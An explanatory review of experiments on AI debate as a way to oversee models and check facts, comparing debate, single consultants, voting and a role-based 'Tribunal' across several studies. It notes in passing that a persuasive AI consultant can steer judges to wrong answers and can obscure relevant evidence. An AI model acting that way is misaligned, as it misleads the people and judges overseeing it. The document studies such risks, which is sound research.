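The best-known successes for competitive debate come from an experiment that gave debaters information the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model read a science-fiction story of around 7,000 tokens and defended different answers to a question about it over three rounds. The judge saw only their arguments. A program marked quotations as verified if they matched the story exactly, and the judge was told to trust only those.

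Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after questioning a single consultant who defended the wrong answer half the time, and 60 per cent with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76, 54 and 48 per cent.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of a speech and using the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. This made judges of debates more accurate, because it helped debaters defending the right answer more than those defending the wrong one. In consultancy, where no opponent could answer, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate. A quotation from the story could often settle the questions in this study, so these results may not hold for other kinds of questions.

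These debates worked partly by finding evidence, like the debate about holidays in Irving and colleagues' example. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the best debates. A judge that can read the source may not need the debate.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on a wider set of nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It also beat a judge answering alone on the tasks where only the debaters could read the source article, but it did not beat a judge that had the article. On the other tasks, debate had little or no advantage over a judge answering alone.

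Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so they also ran a version in which the consultant chose its own answer. The judge was just as likely to believe the consultant when that answer was wrong as when it was right. When a second debater argued against the chosen answer, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

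*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points to one reason a single adviser can be dangerous. In an earlier experiment with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Judges can't ask about a passage they don't know exists, but an opponent that has read the source can bring it up.

### Human judges and disputed facts

Judges in these experiments had no strong opinions on the questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people did have strong opinions. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The correct answers came from scientific articles. Participants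 gave an initial judgement, read arguments from and questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then judged again.

Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent over 448 debates but fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, over 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both the mainstream group and the sceptics. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent but raised the sceptics' from 59.3 to 64.3 per cent. For the sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

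Debate was most useful for protecting correct beliefs. Mainstream participants changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancies. Their confidence also became more realistic, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and what turns out to be true. Lower scores are better, and always answering "50 per cent" scores 0.25. Across all participants, the score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so even after a debate, people's confidence was only a little more informative than a constant "50 per cent".

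As in the earlier experiments, the consultant was wrong about half the time. Participants reached the right answer about 84 per cent of the time when the consultant defended it, and about 37 per cent of the time when the consultant defended the wrong one. If these rates held, a consultant that was right in more than about 70 per cent of cases would have produced better verdicts than the debates did. An opponent is therefore most valuable when the adviser is unreliable or might have a reason to mislead. A user with a trustworthy adviser could lose accuracy by giving equal space to the other side.

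A newer experiment removed the debaters' access to special sources. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Each debater wrote three messages of at most 100 words. About half of the 507 human judges began with a false general belief about their topic.

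Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate on the question they had to answer, a statistically significant gain. After consultancy, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the published percentages, the groups had roughly 90 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the nine-point gap in final accuracy. More than two in five people also answered incorrectly after reading a debate.

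People's confidence was some guide to their accuracy. In a larger sample of people who had read a debate, 61.3 per cent were right overall, compared with 74.0 per cent of those who were at least 75 per cent confident. When several people's verdicts were combined by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other made almost no difference.

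### When the judge is another model

The same study tested AI judges, with less encouraging results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, although this change narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Most of the stronger judges had few wrong answers to correct.

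The researchers also put a true or false general belief about the topic in the judges' instructions. After the debate, accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 given false beliefs and rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent among those given true ones. The opposing arguments seem to have strengthened whatever view these judges began with. But among Gemini 2.5 Pro judges given false beliefs, accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

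When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up right answers 11.1 per cent of the time and wrong ones 27.8 per cent of the time. The paper suggests that wrong views may be more persuasive among similar judges, or that the judges with false beliefs may have held to them more firmly. Since those beliefs came from their instructions, some of this firmness could be obedience. Conformity to the majority affected both groups.

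Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges. After debates about COVID-19, models that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.8 per cent for models without such roles and 70.1 per cent for the human participants. Whether a model can replace a human judge seems to depend on the model, its instructions and the subject, just as the choice of judge could reverse the ranking of feedback on research papers. A user would need to test a judge on similar claims with known answers and count how often arguments change its verdict from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

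### Why a genuine quotation may not support a claim

Verified quotations give the judge something firmer than a debater's word. But an exact match proves only that the words appear in the source.

Suppose the bus operator's report reads, "Journey times fell by 12 per cent on the opening day. Over the first year, the average fell from 40 to 37 minutes." A debater defending the council's draft could quote "Journey times fell by 12 per cent". A program would mark the quotation as verified because those words appear in the report, even though the debater has cut the phrase that limits the figure to a single day.

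Even a complete sentence can mislead when quoted. A report may describe an opponent's view in order to reject it, so quoting only the description would reverse the report's meaning. It would also be misleading to quote a result for one bus route as support for a claim about the whole network.

How far a quotation should shift the judge's log-odds depends on how much likelier it is to be found if the claim is true than if it is false. A long source usually contains sentences that seem to favour each side, and a skilled debater will find them, so one genuine quotation should barely change the judge's opinion. It becomes stronger evidence if an opponent has searched the same source and found nothing that contradicts or limits it. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment could not read the text around a quotation, so they depended on the other debater to supply whatever was missing, and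 nobody did this when there was only a single consultant.

Exact matching can also reject good evidence. An accurate paraphrase fails the check, and a quotation with one altered word may fail too. When evidence is labeled "unverified", the judge has to check it and should not treat the label as proof that the debater made it up.

ColMAD's results suggest that quotation checks add little when the judge has all the material. With Llama as the judge and GPT-4o-mini as the other debater, removing the quotation system lowered the average F2 only from 86.20 to 86.15. The checks should be more useful for long documents that the judge can't read in full, and some fact-checking systems run them in code. After a program confirms that the quoted words are in the source, the judge still has to read the surrounding passage and decide whether it supports the whole claim, including its dates, scope and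 any statement about causes.

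## Does debate catch factual errors in a text?

When checking a finished text, a checker can miss false statements or flag correct ones. A method that catches more errors is not necessarily better at telling correct statements from false ones, because it may only be flagging more statements.

Suppose the council's briefing contains 100 factual statements, ten of them wrong. A checker flags six of the wrong statements and nine of the 90 correct ones. An editor then tosses a coin for each of the 85 unflagged statements and flags the statement if the coin lands heads. On average this catches two of the four remaining errors, raising the total from six to eight, although a coin toss carries no information about the briefing. It also flags about 40 more correct statements, so the share of flags that point to a real error falls from 6 of 15 to about 8 of 57.

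The trick lowers balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct statements passed. A checker that flags everything scores 50 per cent, as does one that flags nothing. The original checker catches 60 per cent of errors and passes 90 per cent of correct statements, so it scores 75 per cent. Adding the coin tosses reduces this to about 63 per cent.

### Adding reviewers without a debate

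In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) measured both kinds of error in a test of dividing a review among several model calls. A program wrote 300 credit memos, the documents in which a lender justifies a loan, and put known errors into them. Each memo had to meet six requirements. For example, the income used to test whether the applicant can afford the loan had to match the income stated earlier. One reviewer checked all six requirements in a single call. In the team, three copies of the same model each checked two requirements. The table gives percentages.

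| Model | Errors caught, one reviewer | Errors caught, three | False alarms, one reviewer | False alarms, three | Balanced accuracy, one reviewer | Balanced accuracy, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.3 | 73.3 | 16.0 | 25.4 | 72.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.2 | 83.4 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 82.5 | 87.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 99.7 | 98.9 |

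Liu focused on errors that come with an explanation, because in a pilot run the team had caught more of these but not more of the unexplained contradictions. One memo listed the applicant's monthly income as NT$37,000 but tested affordability on NT$31,700, with the explanation that the difference was overtime. With three of the models, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of these errors than the model did alone, though only two of the gains passed Liu's strict significance test. Sonnet had already caught all of them alone. False alarms rose with every model, and balanced accuracy changed by two points or less.

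Some of the false alarms arose because reviewers did not know what the others were checking. With Sonnet, the reviewer responsible for the income figure often objected to a sentence that added a housing allowance, which belonged to a requirement it had not seen. When Liu showed each reviewer the other four requirements and explained that others were checking them, Sonnet's false-alarm rate fell from 1.3 to 0.3 per cent and Haiku's from 2.5 to 1.3 per cent. With Haiku, in 17 of the team's 28 false alarms, the reviewer quoted a sentence that was wrong, but under a different requirement.

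Whether the extra errors caught justify the extra false alarms depends on how common errors are. In Liu's memos, 37 per cent of the checks had an error to find, far more than in practice. If only 2 per cent did, 1,000 checks would include 20 errors, and using three Haiku reviewers instead of one would catch about one more error but raise 11 more false alarms. With the Qwen models, there would be 34 to 38 more false alarms for each extra error caught.

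On the Claude models, the team did worse than the single reviewer when that reviewer was asked three times and an error was counted if it reported one at least once. With Haiku, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 95.0 per cent, compared with the team's 92.6, but used more tokens. The team's results also depended on an instruction to decide each requirement once and not return to it. On 100 memos without that instruction, the team's balanced accuracy was lower than one reviewer's with Qwen3.5 27B and Sonnet, but higher with Haiku.

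Liu's reviewers never read each other's findings, so the experiment is evidence only about the effect of adding reviewers. It cannot show whether debate between them would have removed the false alarms or caught more errors.

### A judge, a vote and a Tribunal

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, came closer to a debate by giving models opposing roles. They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that professional fact-checking organisations have investigated. The evidence supported 105 claims, refuted 105, was insufficient for 45 and conflicted for 45. For each claim, every method received the same passages, usually eight, which mixed the evidence recorded for that claim with passages about other claims on related topics. None of the methods could search for more.

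The simplest method was a single judge, one call to a model that read the packet and chose among the four verdicts. The second asked the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict. The third was a procedure that the researchers call a Tribunal:

1. An advocate reads the packet and proposes findings that support or refute the claim, each with a quotation.
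2. A challenger reads the same packet, without the advocate's findings, and looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications.
3. A program checks that every quotation appears in the passage it cites.
4. An auditor reads the claim, the passages and the quotations, and decides what each quotation establishes. It does not know who proposed a quotation or which side the quotation was supposed to help.
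5. The program admits a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposer's.
6. If the admitted findings all point the same way, the program returns that verdict. If they conflict and nothing in the evidence resolves the conflict, it returns "conflicting", and if there are none, it abstains.

Another call generates an explanation of the result. The Tribunal has the roles of an assigned-side debate, but the advocate and the challenger never answer each other. The auditor doesn't see the proposer's view, as a precaution against conformity.

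The researchers ran the methods with Qwen 3.5 models of 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. In the table, a "decided" claim is one that received a verdict other than "not enough information" or an abstention.

| Method | Correct, of 300 | Claims decided | Decided claims correct | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge, 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
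| Tribunal, 9B | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |
| Single judge, 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |
| Tribunal, 27B | 156 | 153 | 79% | 16,709 |

Across six ways of assigning models to the roles, the Tribunal alone was right on 153 to 164 claims, always fewer than the small judge. Its verdicts were about as reliable as the judge's, but it gave far fewer of them. With the 9B model it abstained on 132 claims, and the judge was right on 63 of those. The researchers scored an abstention as "not enough information", so it counted as correct on claims where that was the right verdict. The Tribunal also had almost no way to get the 45 conflicting claims right, because the auditor rarely accepted findings on both sides.

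The Tribunal did better when used to correct the judge, with its verdict replacing the judge's unless it abstained. With these corrections, the 9B judge was right on 195 claims, one fewer than the vote of five, using about 21,000 tokens per claim. The corrections fixed 16 wrong verdicts and overturned 7 right ones. The corrections and the vote of five each improved on the single judge by about three percentage points, but the uncertainty range for the Tribunal's gain extended down to zero. Assigning roles therefore did about as well as asking one model five times, much as debate had roughly matched a vote on questions with short answers.

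The vote looks better than the Tribunal alone for finding false claims. Of the 105 refuted claims, the vote recognised 83, the single judge 74 and the 9B Tribunal 61. The vote also got two more of the supported claims right than the single judge did, so it did not find more false claims merely by being more willing to call claims false.

In exchange, the Tribunal provides a record of quotations that a person can inspect. The record's value depends on whether the quotations justify the verdict, but in this comparison Pavlíček and colleagues checked only whether the verdict was correct. In their previous comparison, the Tribunal corrected three of the judge's mistakes, but two of those corrections rested on unsound reasoning.

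The larger 27B judge did surprisingly poorly. It answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B judge. One claim said that a court had jailed two named men for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The packet described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, but the 27B judge did not, because nothing linked the names to the event. This is a stricter reading of the prompt, which asked for evidence of the whole claim, and some editors would prefer it. The researchers had also developed that prompt with the 9B model, compressed all the models to run on one machine and switched off their reasoning. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that larger models are worse fact-checkers.

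### Why the auditor mattered most

Two versions of the Tribunal that shared an auditor reached the same outcome on 85 to 95 per cent of claims, whichever models proposed the findings. Versions that shared the proposers but had Qwen auditors of different sizes agreed on only 72 to 75 per cent.

The design explains this, because proposers can only put forward quotations and the verdict depends on how the auditor interprets them. The auditor is in effect a second judge, and auditors differ in how readily they decide. With the same 9B proposers, the 9B auditor admitted 106 supporting findings and the 27B auditor admitted 68, so the Tribunal recognised 69 supported claims with the 9B auditor and 47 with the 27B auditor. A weak challenger, by contrast, did no visible harm. Nvidia's Nemotron model was right on only 99 claims as a single judge, but a Tribunal with Nemotron as challenger was right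 on 161.

The researchers had expected a larger auditor to make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable. But 79 per cent of verdicts were correct with small proposers and a large auditor, and 81 per cent with large proposers and a small auditor, a difference well within chance. They had also expected an auditor from another model family to share fewer errors with the judge. When they replaced the Qwen auditor with Google's Gemma 4 31B and kept the 27B Qwen proposers, correct results rose from 156 to 164, which could also be chance. If anything, the Tribunal corrected a slightly smaller share of the judge's mistakes with the Gemma auditor. On claims that the 27B judge got wrong and the Tribunal decided, the Tribunal was wrong on 32 of 59 with Gemma and 24 of 52 with Qwen.

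One reason is that the two larger models already made similar mistakes as single judges. Gemma and the 27B Qwen had an error consistency of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. The two Qwen models, though from the same family, scored 0.52. The largest improvement came from combining a reluctant judge with a more decisive auditor. Correction by a Tribunal with 27B proposers and the 9B auditor raised the 27B judge from 156 correct verdicts to 186, a gain of ten points, but the 9B judge alone also reached 186 in a single call. Pavlíček and colleagues recommend choosing the auditor by how it behaves as a judge on similar evidence, not by its size.

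### When a checker should abstain

A checker should abstain only when the evidence doesn't settle the question. To test whether checkers abstain when they should, the researchers removed the evidence recorded for each claim and left only passages written about other claims. A careful checker should then have abstained nearly every time.

The 9B judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge decided 21. The Tribunal decided 38 with the 9B model in every role, not clearly fewer than the 9B judge, and 25 with the 27B model as auditor. Most of these verdicts matched the correct ones. Some of the remaining passages may have been relevant, or the models may have answered from what they learned in training, so not every such verdict was a mistake.

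One claim stated that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The packet contained a passage about an unrelated news story published by a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted the passage as refuting the claim, and the 9B auditor agreed, attributing the claim to a prank website. The quotation was genuine, so the program accepted it and returned "refuted". The 27B auditor classified the passage as unrelated to the claim, and the Tribunal abstained.

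The Tribunal could also abstain when the evidence was clear. Another claim put tourism at 24 per cent of Kenya's economy, while the packet gave figures of 10, 10.9 and 8.2 per cent. All three judges that the researchers compared on this claim refuted it, but all six versions of the Tribunal abstained. In one version, both proposers and the auditor agreed that the claim was false, but a rule in the program rejected the comparison because the claim did not state a period. Someone who reads only the verdict can't tell this kind of abstention from one caused by missing evidence.

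In a debate with a full exchange, the model that gives the verdict can have a similar problem. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DebateCV, a system in which one debater supports a claim and another attacks it, using the same evidence. After each round, a moderator summarises the arguments and decides whether to continue. When the debate ends, the moderator chooses among four verdicts like those in the Tribunal test. The researchers tested the system on 500 AVeriTeC claims, with GPT-4o-mini as both debaters and the small model Llama 3.1 8B as moderator.

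The untrained moderator gave neutral verdicts too often. It answered "conflicting evidence" for 26.2 per cent of the claims that called for a different verdict, compared with 12.6 per cent for Llama in a single pass. For "not enough evidence", the figures were 9.4 and 4.5 per cent. A neutral verdict on a false claim is a missed error. He and colleagues suspect that the moderator was avoiding verdicts that would contradict either debater. The debate format may also contribute, because a debater assigned to defend a plainly false claim will still argue for it and so make it look disputed.

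Debate still raised accuracy from 45.6 to 53.4 per cent, though part of that gain may have come from using a different model for the debaters than for the single pass. He and colleagues then trained the moderator on debates about claims with known verdicts. The two rates of wrongly neutral verdicts fell to 1.5 and 2.0 per cent, and accuracy rose to 72.0 per cent. But Llama trained to check claims without debate scored 70.2 per cent. Without the second stage of the moderator's training, which contrasted its wrong verdicts with the right ones, the debate system scored 67.2 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from training, and debate added little.

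### New evidence or more rounds?

Debaters who share a packet can reinterpret it and point out what the others overlooked, but they can't discover what it leaves out. If the council's table shows only that the average bus journey fell from 40 to 37 minutes, two debaters could argue for ten rounds without settling whether the operator has fuller data behind the 12 per cent figure. One search that found the operator's report, in which 12 per cent describes the opening day, would settle it. This is a reason to expect that searching again during a debate, usually called retrieval, would help more than further rounds on the same material.

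DebateCV's results fit that expectation. With evidence from an automatic search, GPT-4o scored 52.2 per cent in a single pass and 57.4 as the moderator of a debate, a gain of about five points. With the evidence that human fact-checkers had used, it scored 64.2 in a single pass, 12 points more than with the search evidence. Most of the untrained moderator's correct verdicts came in debates that ended after one round, and its error rate rose in longer ones. Harder claims probably take longer to debate, so the extra rounds may not have caused the errors.

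In *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification*, Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026) built retrieval into the debate. Their system, PROClaim, stages a trial in which a plaintiff defends a claim about COVID-19 and a defence counsel attacks it. In every round, each side names a gap in the evidence and proposes a search of medical abstracts. A model acting as the court refines the search, and a program discards results that closely resemble evidence the two sides already have. Three judges from different model families decide by majority.

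PROClaim reached 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.7 for ordinary debate. Without searches during the debate, its accuracy fell by 7.5 points. The judges also agreed with each other more often despite being right less often, so their agreement was a poor sign that they had seen enough evidence. The debaters also review their own performance, which helps to end a debate that has stopped making progress. These reviews cut the average debate from 7.06 rounds to 5.47 and changed accuracy by no more than 0.8 points.

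These figures are only weak evidence that searching helps more than arguing. PROClaim's three runs scored 95.0, 81.7 and 79.0 per cent, so a difference of 7.5 points is smaller than the spread between runs of the same system. Chowdhury and colleagues used only claims with a definite answer and counted an "inconclusive" verdict as "supported". A true claim that the judges could not settle therefore counted as correct, and the experiment can't show whether the system abstains when it should.

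A second system, *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), shows more clearly which part of retrieval helps. One debater searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the web. After each round, both can revise their searches in response to their opponent's answer. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 claims from each of four datasets.

Two debaters without any search tool averaged 51.8 per cent. Two with the same tool averaged about 63, and two with different tools averaged 71.0. This gives some support to Qian's suggestion that debaters should have different information or tools. Rewriting the searches during the debate mattered much less, adding between 0 and 2.5 points (at most five claims out of 200) compared with searching for the original claim every time. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having good sources, and little from adapting the search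 to the argument.

Jeong and colleagues varied the number of rounds on only one dataset. Accuracy was lowest after the first round, rose until the third and fell slightly at the fourth. Each round added both a search and an exchange, so the early gains could have come from either.

Searching does not automatically help either. In the same experiments, GPT-4o-mini working alone averaged 44.0 per cent with a search tool and 47.0 without one, because it often retrieved irrelevant or incomplete documents. Pavlíček and colleagues found much the same in their earlier comparison, which used archived web pages. Giving the single judge one further search and a second verdict did not change whether it was right on any of 100 claims. Their Tribunal could also search, but it was right on three fewer claims than the judge in each of two sets of 100, and it made about 12 to 13 times as many calls. Between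 8 and 11 per cent of its hearings never finished, but almost all did once the researchers fixed the evidence in advance.

None of these experiments compared an extra search with an extra round of debate at the same cost. The evidence favoring retrieval over extra rounds therefore comes from tests that removed parts from complete systems, mostly with older or smaller models and a few hundred claims.
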